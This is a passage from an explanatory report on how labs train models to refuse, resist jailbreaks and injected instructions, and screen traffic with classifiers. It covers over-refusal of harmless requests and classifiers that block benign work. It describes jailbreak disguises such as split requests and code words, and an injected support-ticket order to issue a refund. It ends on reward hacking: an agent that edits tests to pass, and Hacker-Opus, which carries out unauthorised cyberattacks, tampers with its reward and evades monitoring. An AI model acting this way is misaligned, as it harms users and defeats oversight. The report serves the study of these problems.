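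Full matching also takes more memory. Upstage's vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, and storing the teacher's probability for each one at every position takes about 26 gigabytes for one small batch. Like DeepSeek, Upstage avoids this by saving the teacher's much smaller internal state and reconstructing the probabilities when it needs them.

NVIDIA nevertheless found in preliminary experiments that matching more of the teacher's distribution brought no improvement and did consistently worse on some agent benchmarks, including Terminal Bench. NVIDIA suspects that full matching is too strict when the student writes something the teacher rarely would. Park and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the same situation, because the full calculation remains well defined there. Both observations can be true, since an exact calculation can still reproduce a poor prediction.

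The published evidence doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek and Upstage give no scores for the single-token method on their models. NVIDIA gives no figures for its trials and doesn't specify which divergence they used. Other developers also differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the full vocabulary, while *Motif 3* uses single tokens even though its software supports both.

### Skills outside the training prompts

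A student model can match its teachers on familiar tests but lose ability elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics teachers from Qwen3-8B and distilled them back into the same model. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training problems, but scored 2% to 16% below the original model on harder competition problems. Students distilled from several teachers lost an average of 11.2 points on these harder problems, and models trained with mixed reinforcement learning lost 15.7 points.

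The teachers' own decline on the harder problems does not seem to fully explain the students' decline. The student still finished 3 points below its starting level when the teacher was the stronger Qwen3-32B.

Their grouping of the tests makes the losses look somewhat more general than they are. They counted a test as unfamiliar if at least one of their three specialist teachers scored 97% or less of the original model's score, so they chose the unfamiliar tests partly because a teacher had got worse at them. A separate experiment with a tiny model avoids this problem by measuring difficulty as the number of arithmetic operations. In that experiment, the student gained 93% to 96% as much as its teacher on problems of the length used in training, and 76% to 86% as much on longer ones.

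Using several skills in one task was harder still. One student improved on separate tests of coding and of reading long documents, but did no better than the original model on coding tasks that involved long documents. On three such combinations of skills, merged models scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

These experiments used much narrower prompts than a frontier developer would. Wang and colleagues eliminated the forgetting by using both broader data and more capable teachers. They also reduced it by mixing in training that preserves the original model's behaviour, much as NVIDIA does with its frozen copy.

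*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) points out that methods that route each answer to one teacher don't test whether that teacher's corrections are compatible with the other teachers' skills. A mathematics teacher's update could therefore weaken the student's coding without any coding teacher having scored the answer. To measure this kind of imbalance, *Open-MOPD* (2026) compares a student trained by three teachers, for mathematics, code and instruction following, with students trained by only one of them.

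### Whether refusals survive

Merging could also affect safety. A merged model might keep its coding score but refuse fewer harmful requests, or start refusing harmless ones. NVIDIA's teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra included one for resisting hidden instructions, and Upstage's for Solar Open 2 included one for safety. Neither company has published refusal rates or attack success rates from before and after merging.

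The closest measurement is a test of factual honesty, which rewards a model for not inventing answers. Nemotron 3 Ultra's score rose from 46.3 to 78.7, while its teacher scored 87.0. This shows that merging can transfer a tendency to hold back when the model doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't show that the model will refuse dangerous requests that it is able to answer.

Research on smaller models suggests that on-policy distillation can transfer safety behaviour. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student became more resistant to attack when a safer teacher gave feedback on the student's own answers than when the student trained on the teacher's answers. Training on the teacher's answers could even leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises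 Safety* (2026) reports a similar failure after fine-tuning students on about 28,000 refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini.

Whether students inherit over-refusal is less predictable. The safety teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet its students did not learn to over-refuse. The researchers detected the students' refusals by searching for set phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently. A teacher's over-refusal can still be a problem. With one prompt format in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the student only 10%, so matching the teacher perfectly would have made the student about three times as likely to refuse them.

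None of these safety experiments merged a safety teacher with specialists in coding, mathematics and other skills. To test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after such a merge, a developer would have to run the same harmful and harmless prompts, and the same attacks, on the student before merging, the safety teacher and the merged model.

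## Training a model what to refuse

To train a model on a content policy written for people, a developer has to turn it into labelled prompts, example answers and a reward. Together these set the model's *refusal boundary*, the line between requests it helps with and requests it declines. A model gives dangerous help if this boundary is too loose and *over-refuses*, declining requests that the policy allows, if it is too strict.

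### From a policy to labelled prompts

OpenAI divides its policy into categories such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and private data, and writes a separate specification of safe and unsafe output for each. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company changed the specification for illicit wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model refused any prompt that sought, or came close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new version restricts the answer instead, forbidding any that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if they ask for information that the policy would otherwise allow.

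For *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft labels each safety prompt as harmful or borderline and attaches a target response:

- **Harmful prompts** ask for something that the policy forbids at least in part. The target is a full refusal, or a partial one that declines the unsafe portion and offers a safe alternative. Contractors, internal red-teamers and automated attacks supply these prompts.
- **Borderline prompts** touch on a sensitive subject but have an acceptable answer, and the target is to give it without hedging. Some come from a collection that Microsoft carries over from one generation of data to the next. Others are ordinary training prompts that its safety annotation picks out as close to the policy's limits.

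Training needs both kinds, because a model that saw only harmful prompts could earn full marks by refusing everything.

Labs use the labels at different stages of training. NVIDIA includes safety in the two-stage supervised fine-tuning of the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, alongside reasoning, chat and agent work. OpenAI uses its specifications in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Microsoft first uses its labels to reward the helpfulness and safety specialist, then fine-tunes the merged model on a filtered set of that specialist's answers.

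### Where the boundary should go

A prompt seldom reveals what the user will do with the answer. Let *p* be the probability that a full answer would cause harm, *C<sub>h</sub>* the cost of a harmful answer and *C<sub>r</sub>* the cost of a needless refusal. Answering has an expected cost of *pC<sub>h</sub>* and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C<sub>r</sub>*, so answering is better when

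$$p\,C_h < (1-p)\,C_r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}$$

If the penalty is 9 points for a harmful answer and 1 point for a needless refusal, the model should answer when the probability of harm is below 10%. If the penalty for a harmful answer is 999 points, as it might be for a question about nerve agents, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The same calculation determines when a model should admit that it doesn't know, with error in place of harm.

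The calculation changes if the model can also give a general overview without operational detail. Suppose the overview costs a legitimate user 0.3, because some of the answer is missing, and costs 0.5 when the user means harm, because even general information helps a little:

| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if it is harmful | Best when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
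| Full answer | 0 | 9 | below 3.4% |
| Overview | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.4% to 58% |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | above 58% |

When the probability of harm is 10%, a full answer and a refusal both have an expected loss of 0.9, while an overview has an expected loss of only 0.32. The numbers are invented, but they show that partial answers replace some full answers as well as many refusals. A user whose request carries a 5% chance of harm would have received a full answer if the model could only answer fully or refuse, but now receives an overview.

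### From refusing requests to limiting answers

OpenAI published two earlier methods in 2024. *Rule-based rewards* split a policy into clauses and gave the model feedback on each one. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, taught the model to reason about the policy before answering. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI built the fine-tuning examples in four steps:

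1. It added the relevant specification to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A judge model with access to the specification filtered out unsafe answers.
4. OpenAI paired the remaining reasoning and answers with the original prompts, leaving out the specification.

The model learned to apply the rules without having them in its prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for refusing when it should.

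This training could still make the decision depend on how a user phrased a request. Yuan and colleagues give two versions of a question that both ask for the electrical set-up needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. When the question read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered it in full, with component specifications, but it refused the version that opened by asking how to light the material remotely. Such requests are *dual-use*, since the material is common in fireworks but the answer could also help someone build a weapon.

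OpenAI introduced *safe completions* with GPT-5 in August 2025. It kept the fine-tuning method but replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is

$$r = h \times s$$

where *s* is its safety and *h* its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0 and a minor one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining the refusal and offering something useful instead.

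Unlike Microsoft's gate, the product still gives some reward to an answer with a minor violation. Here are some invented scores for answers to the question about car thieves, with the gate simplified so that a compliant answer earns its helpfulness score:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
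| Overview plus one usable detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores gives an answer with a slight violation a higher reward than one with no violation. The gate prevents that, but it gives a slight violation the same reward as full instructions, so the model doesn't learn that full instructions are worse.

### How safe completions performed

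Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini and had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training. They differed only in whether that training used refusals or safe completions. The other pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

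In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Overall safety was about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, though the method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

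| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair, judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5, answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5, judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal, and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

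The controlled model's largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where its score rose by more than a point out of 4. Part of that gain may come from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain one or two points by declining more constructively, without giving the user any more of what they asked for. The automated ratings also leave out unsafe answers, which may have been the refusal-trained models' most useful ones. The human comparisons avoid this second problem because reviewers judged the helpfulness of unsafe answers too.

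A developer could try to gain those points without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes this approach, keeping the model's refusals but adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Different boundaries for different users

OpenAI still measures its models by safe completions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mainly reports the share of conversations in which the model's responses and actions stay within the policy. OpenAI ran these tests without the outside safeguards that protect the public product. On harmful requests, Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats to its answers. Its score on hateful content fell slightly in tests with images, but the drop was not statistically significant.

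The test conversations are difficult cases from real use, chosen because existing models handled them badly, so the scores don't estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use. Choosing cases this way can also favour a new model over the models whose failures were used to select them.

Some of the hardest cases involve signs of self-harm or violence that no single message reveals, so the model has to notice a pattern across the conversation. OpenAI also reports significant gains on these cases. In agent tasks, OpenAI checks the model's actions as well as its final reply, because the model might refuse a request only after carrying it out, for example by placing an order.

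Astra's boundary also depends on the user. OpenAI trained it to apply stricter limits for users believed to be under 18, including on sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra outperformed Sol in all six categories tested for this age group, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. If OpenAI has flagged a user, adult or teenager, as potentially high-risk, it can also make Astra more cautious across a wider range of dual-use subjects. In the formula above, a user's age can raise the cost of a harmful answer and a flag raises the probability of harm, and either change makes a full answer harder to justify.

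### Penalising both mistakes in one reward

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects in the same reward, which combines them according to the severity of the potential harm. *MAI-Thinking-1* gives more detail on how Microsoft does this. Its judges score each response in three ways:

- **Policy compliance** is whether the response breaks the safety policy.
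- **Engagement** is how closely the response matches its target of refusing, partly refusing or answering. Microsoft penalises both over-refusal and compliance with severe requests.
- **Style** covers tone. A reply to someone who mentions self-harm should acknowledge the difficulty without moralising or recounting traumatic events back to them.

Microsoft takes a weighted average of the judges' scores and those of its human-preference reward model, but only for responses that comply with the policy.

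If someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a refusal breaks no rule and so passes the gate, but it loses points for engagement and probably for quality. It therefore scores lower than a useful warning but normally higher than a forbidden answer.

The gate gives every violation the same minimum, regardless of severity. Severity may still affect the reward through the engagement score, which depends on whether the target is a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer. Microsoft gives no severity weights, so an outsider can't calculate how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one dangerous answer.

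Microsoft's final round of reinforcement learning also corrects over-refusal in the merged model. The company does not report over-refusal rates before and after this round, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### How to count needless refusals

To measure over-refusal, a developer needs requests that resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer. OpenAI mixed such requests into its biology test. Microsoft built a benchmark of low-risk requests and uses a judge to flag refusals, hedging and unwarranted partial refusals. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses flagged, and Microsoft reports helpfulness as 1 minus that rate.

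Microsoft pairs this figure with a safety pass rate, the share of responses to highly sensitive requests that score above 3 on a five-point safety scale. Neither number is very informative alone, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety and zero on helpfulness.

Before grading a response, model judges classify the request by harm category, sensitivity, apparent intent and likely purpose, and check whether it is a disguised attack. They do this several times and take the majority verdict. A dangerous topic alone doesn't count as evidence of bad intent. Another judge then writes what a good response should do. For requests that seem harmless or unclear, Microsoft uses a fixed standard that penalises hedging and needless refusal.

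Microsoft used these measures to compare its model, MAI-Thinking-1, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; elections and politics; hate; self-harm; cyber harm; illegal content; sexual content; and regulated goods. MAI-Thinking-1 did better on safety, helpfulness or both in five categories, with the largest gains on weapons, self-harm, and elections and politics. Microsoft plots the results without giving exact values, but both models score between 50% and 100% on helpfulness and between 75% and 100% on safety in every category.

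Microsoft's model has an advantage in this comparison because Microsoft graded both models against its own policy. A refusal that counts as needless under Microsoft's rules could be correct under Anthropic's. Microsoft also favours test prompts that its model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which helps it find improvements but makes the rates a poor guide to everyday use.

Safety test results can also depend on how long a model reasons before answering. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, because the vast majority of use happens there. A model that has learned to think through a policy has less chance to do so at those settings.

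### Whether safety has to cost helpfulness

Ordinary preference training can produce a steep trade-off. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with direct preference optimization on safety data, helpfulness data or both. Model judges did the scoring:

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
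|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both together, choosing from 16 answers per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Huang and Lin's team attributes the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. On purely harmful requests, over 30% of the model's answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and generating 64 answers instead of 16 didn't raise the highest score. If every safe answer to a prompt is unhelpful, training on that prompt can only teach the model to be safe and unhelpful.

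Huang and colleagues' method, MORA, uses a language model to rewrite such prompts, combining each one with a request that has a complementary purpose, so that a good answer has to be both safe and useful. The model being trained then answers several versions. The researchers keep the version with the largest gap between its best acceptable answer and its worst unacceptable one, and train on those two answers. They report an average improvement of 4.6% from training on both goals together. When they trained on one goal after another, individual measures improved by 5% to 12.4%, and more than 97% of answers were harmless.

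These results show that poor training data can make the trade-off worse than it needs to be, but they don't show that the trade-off disappears. Even without rewritten prompts, the model trained on both goals together beat the starting model on both measures, but it still scored 14 points lower on helpfulness than the model trained for helpfulness alone. MORA also rewrites training prompts, but a request for nothing but a working weapon has no answer that is both harmless and fully responsive, however the developer trains on other prompts.

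OpenAI's results support a similarly limited conclusion. It calls Astra a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that the model does better on safety or helpfulness without doing worse on the other. This shows that earlier models fell short of what was possible, but a developer could still face a trade-off in improving Astra further. Microsoft plans for such a trade-off when it sets internal safety thresholds, by plotting the training recipes it has tried and looking for the point where further gains in safety start to bring disproportionately more over-refusal or lower quality.

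Limiting answers to dual-use requests also disadvantages legitimate users. When given the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 left out the currents and battery specifications that o3 had supplied. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed professional would get less from that answer than from o3's. Better training can't enable a model to distinguish that professional from an attacker by the prompt alone, because both could type the same words.

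## Training against jailbreaks and injected instructions

A user can sometimes jailbreak a model by disguising a request for dangerous help that it would refuse if worded plainly. A *prompt injection* is an attack on the user by a third party, who hides instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent reads while it works. The model should decline a jailbreak, but when it encounters an injection, it should ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task.

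### Why a disguise can work

Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse prompts like those in its training data. The developer hopes that this carries over to other wordings. But the model can understand a much wider range of requests, because it learned in pretraining to read many languages, interpret metaphors and combine text scattered across several files. No set of safety examples covers every combination of these. A disguised request gets through when the model can still decode it but the prompt looks more like ordinary coding or fiction than like anything the model learned to refuse. Even a change of tone can be enough, as with o3 and the pyrotechnics question.

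According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers still got past the company's safeguards with two broad types of disguise. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other has the model write its answer in code words or riddles, so the output looks harmless by itself. Both can make the model less capable. Under some jailbreaks, its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied between attacks, so Anthropic expects attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

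### Training on attacks that succeed

Adversarial training uses successful attacks as training material, in a loop:

1. People or an attacker model search for inputs that make the current model misbehave.
2. The developer pairs each successful attack with the right response. For a jailbreak, this is a refusal or a safe partial answer. For an injection, it is the user's task, completed as if the planted text were not there.
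3. The model trains on these pairs, or practises on the attacks by reinforcement learning.
4. The search starts again on the updated model, because the old attacks now mostly fail.

As in ordinary refusal training, the training set needs to include harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, or the model may learn to refuse all role-play. The attacks, like coding tasks, also need to be neither too easy nor too hard, because with GRPO the model learns nothing from an attack it always or never resists.

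The loop covers only attacks that someone has found. A developer can estimate how well the training carries over to new attacks by leaving one whole family of attacks out of training and testing on that family afterwards. This is a much harder test than using new wordings of attacks used in training.

### A support ticket with an order in it

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained an agentic safety teacher, one of the specialist models it later merged, to resist injected instructions. The training tasks imitate office work in various businesses. The user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to read a record. The record contains an instruction planted in text that suits the setting, such as chart notes, a case summary, a product description, a résumé or a support ticket. The instruction is meant to cause one of four harms: an unauthorised action, a change to data, a denial of service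 or data theft.

Each planted instruction targets a sensitive tool that can make changes, and the user's task requires a different tool. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a support ticket that tells the agent to refund a particular account. The summary requires only the tool that reads tickets, so if the log shows a refund to that account, the agent followed the planted instruction.

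NVIDIA used two of its smaller models to make the attacks harder. Nemotron 3 Super, the attacker, repeatedly rewrote the planted instruction until Nemotron 3 Nano, the defender, followed it. NVIDIA kept only the attacks that succeeded. In training and evaluation, a program checked the agent's tool calls and counted an injection as resisted only if none of them used the attacker's target tool with the target arguments.

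This turns a vague safety goal, that an agent shouldn't let strangers give it orders, into a verifiable reward. The check has an advantage over a model judge, which would have to read the planted text and might follow it too. But the program sees only one kind of failure:

| What the agent does with the ticket | Verdict | Good outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises it and issues no refund | Resisted | Yes |
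| Refunds the account that the ticket names | Not resisted | No |
| Never opens the ticket | Resisted | No, the user gets no summary |
| Issues a refund with other details | Resisted | No |
| Tells the user that the company has approved the refund | Resisted | No, the ticket has shaped the answer |

NVIDIA says the teacher learns both to complete the user's task and to ignore the injection, but the rule it gives checks only for the forbidden call. A second check on the finished task would catch the agent that never opens the ticket. The false claim about the approved refund is harder to catch because it appears in prose. The design also leaves out attacks that misuse the tool the task requires, such as changing the recipient of an email the user asked the agent to send.

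The choice of defender also limits the attacks. Nano has 30 billion parameters and Ultra has 550 billion, so text that fools Nano may be too easy for Ultra to learn much from. Some attacks may have survived by luck. If each of 20 rewrites has a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. The size of the benefit is unknown without published attack success rates from before and after merging.

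### Safeguard classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The list would permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making a banned chemical weapon.

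Anthropic's first version stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have got past Claude's training. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), these drawbacks limited how widely the system could be deployed.

The first version used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, so it could miss an answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange. This cut successful jailbreaks in human red-teaming by more than half but required 50% more computation.

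Anthropic solved the compute problem by first screening all traffic with a *probe*, a very simple classifier that needs little compute. The probe looks for signs of harmful content in the model's activations, the internal values a model computes as it writes and normally discards. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the stronger classifier. If that classifier uses 30% as much compute as the model itself but checks only 2% of the traffic, for example, it adds just 0.6% to the total. False alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

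Anthropic estimates that the complete system requires roughly 1% extra computing. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no *universal jailbreak*, meaning a single technique that works across many harmful requests.

### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations with identical weights, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable has extra classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the classifiers also cover the development of frontier language models.

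When a classifier fires in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the app tells the user. An answer from Opus is more useful to most users than a refusal. For developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API, the default is to block the request and give a reason, but they can opt in to the same rerouting.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

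| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow |

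The classifier deliberately blocks the requests in the third row, which are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a *safety margin*, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked almost every biology query.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted. Most of the people affected probably had no bad intent, because attackers are rare. For example, if one in 10,000 sessions is malicious and the classifiers interrupt 400 of the 10,000, at least 399 of those interruptions affect harmless users.

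The interruptions are also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or rerouted them to Opus. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Later updates reduced the number of blocks:

- **August.** Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts the drop in biology fallbacks at about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.
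- **September.** Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic widened the cyber safety margin again. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, the classifiers nevertheless produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Fable 5.1 could also search source code for vulnerabilities.
- **November.** Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the arrangement of one model in two configurations. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

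A lower block rate could mean that a classifier blocks fewer harmless requests or that it lets more harmful ones through. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would make the lower rate a real improvement, but readers can't confirm this from the block counts alone.

### Robustness with and without outside safeguards

Anthropic's tests allow a few comparisons of the same model with and without a particular safeguard:

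| Test | Added safeguard | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of an earlier Claude model | First-generation classifiers | 86% | 4.4% |
| Injections during web browsing, Fable 5.1 | A setting called auto mode | 2.64% | 0% |
| Long conversations about biological weapons, 5.1 model | Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt | 27% | 11% |

The rows measure different things, so the browsing figure doesn't show that injections are easier to stop than jailbreaks. In each row, though, the added layer caught most of what the model's own training had missed.

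Another test of Fable's cyber safeguards gives an automated attacker 400 turns to get the model to complete a short offensive task. The attacker can rewind the conversation whenever it is blocked. It succeeded 4.6% of the time against Fable 5 and 4.5% against Fable 5.1. Most of the tasks are simple, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

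Models' trained resistance to injections has improved. Mythos 5 got the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model yet on its external test of indirect injections. Anthropic describes the training behind these results in less detail than NVIDIA does for its own, so it's unclear whether a method like NVIDIA's would produce them.

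The two layers can also interfere with each other. Of 29 successful injections in the browsing tests of Fable 5.1, 21 worked against a fallback model, which was Opus 4.8 in 20 cases. In the coding tests, every successful injection worked against a fallback model. So when a classifier reroutes a request to keep dangerous knowledge from the user, the user's task can end up with a model that strangers can manipulate more easily. Stopping the task or falling back to a more robust model would reduce that risk.

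### What each layer costs and how fast it can change

| | Training the model | Outside classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Paid during training, with nothing extra per answer | 23.7% extra computing in the first version, about 1% in the second |
| False alarms | Needless refusals, which more training can reduce | Blocked or rerouted requests, which the developer can adjust by moving a threshold |
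| Speed of repair | Usually the next model | Weeks |
| If the weights are public | Remains until someone trains it away | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |

Soon after Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. By 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

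The same model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the instructions claude.ai gives the model, and deferred fixing it in training to future releases. New training can also undo earlier gains. In long conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses through the API fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noted some declines in the November model's harmlessness scores too, though most remained very high.

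Using both layers helps most when they fail on different attacks. In the first row of the robustness table, 86% of attacks beat the model's training, and about 5% of those also beat the classifiers. If better training stopped half of the attacks that now get past it, the share that beat both layers would halve only if the classifiers had been missing the newly stopped attacks at least as often as the rest. If the classifiers had already been catching all of the newly stopped attacks, that share wouldn't change.

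Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the classifiers that sit outside the model, whether the weights were published or stolen. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The stolen copy would keep its trained refusals, but whoever had it could remove them with further training. Anthropic itself tests dangerous abilities on a version of the model without its harmlessness safeguards.

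Once a model's weights are published, users should be less likely to remove its resistance to injected instructions than its refusals. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to remove the refusals from an open-weight model such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, but a company that uses the same model to read its support tickets would want to keep the injection training because it protects the company.

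## What reward hacking does to a model's behaviour

The exploits described so far mostly damaged the skill being trained. For example, a model that was rewarded for writing the word "python" got worse at arithmetic. But a language model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update that reinforces cheating in one environment can also change how the model acts in others.

### How cheating can spread

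Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it edits the test until the test passes. Training then reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning that led the agent to find out what decides the score and satisfy that. This reasoning works wherever the model is scored, even though the command that changed the file is useless for most other tasks. Training could also strengthen a broader tendency to break rules if the model learned in pretraining that people who cheat in one setting often behave badly in others.

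Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

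Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in production training could lead to emergent misalignment. Its August 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, describes Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus that Anthropic trained on 80 production environments it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

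Anthropic found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Hacker-Opus did no worse than ordinary Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but complied when the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This looks more like a habit of satisfying graders than a general tendency to misbehave.

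A developer who tested Hacker-Opus only with ordinary chat would therefore have found little wrong. Chat-only safety training has the same weakness, because it rewards good behaviour in the setting where the model already behaves well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when a prompt contains the right contextual cue.

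Hacker-Opus is close to a worst case, because Anthropic picked its environments for their loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared training runs and found that misalignment rose when a model began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. This suggests that hacking itself contributes to misalignment, beyond any effect of reinforcement learning in general, although the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

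### Hacking in real training runs

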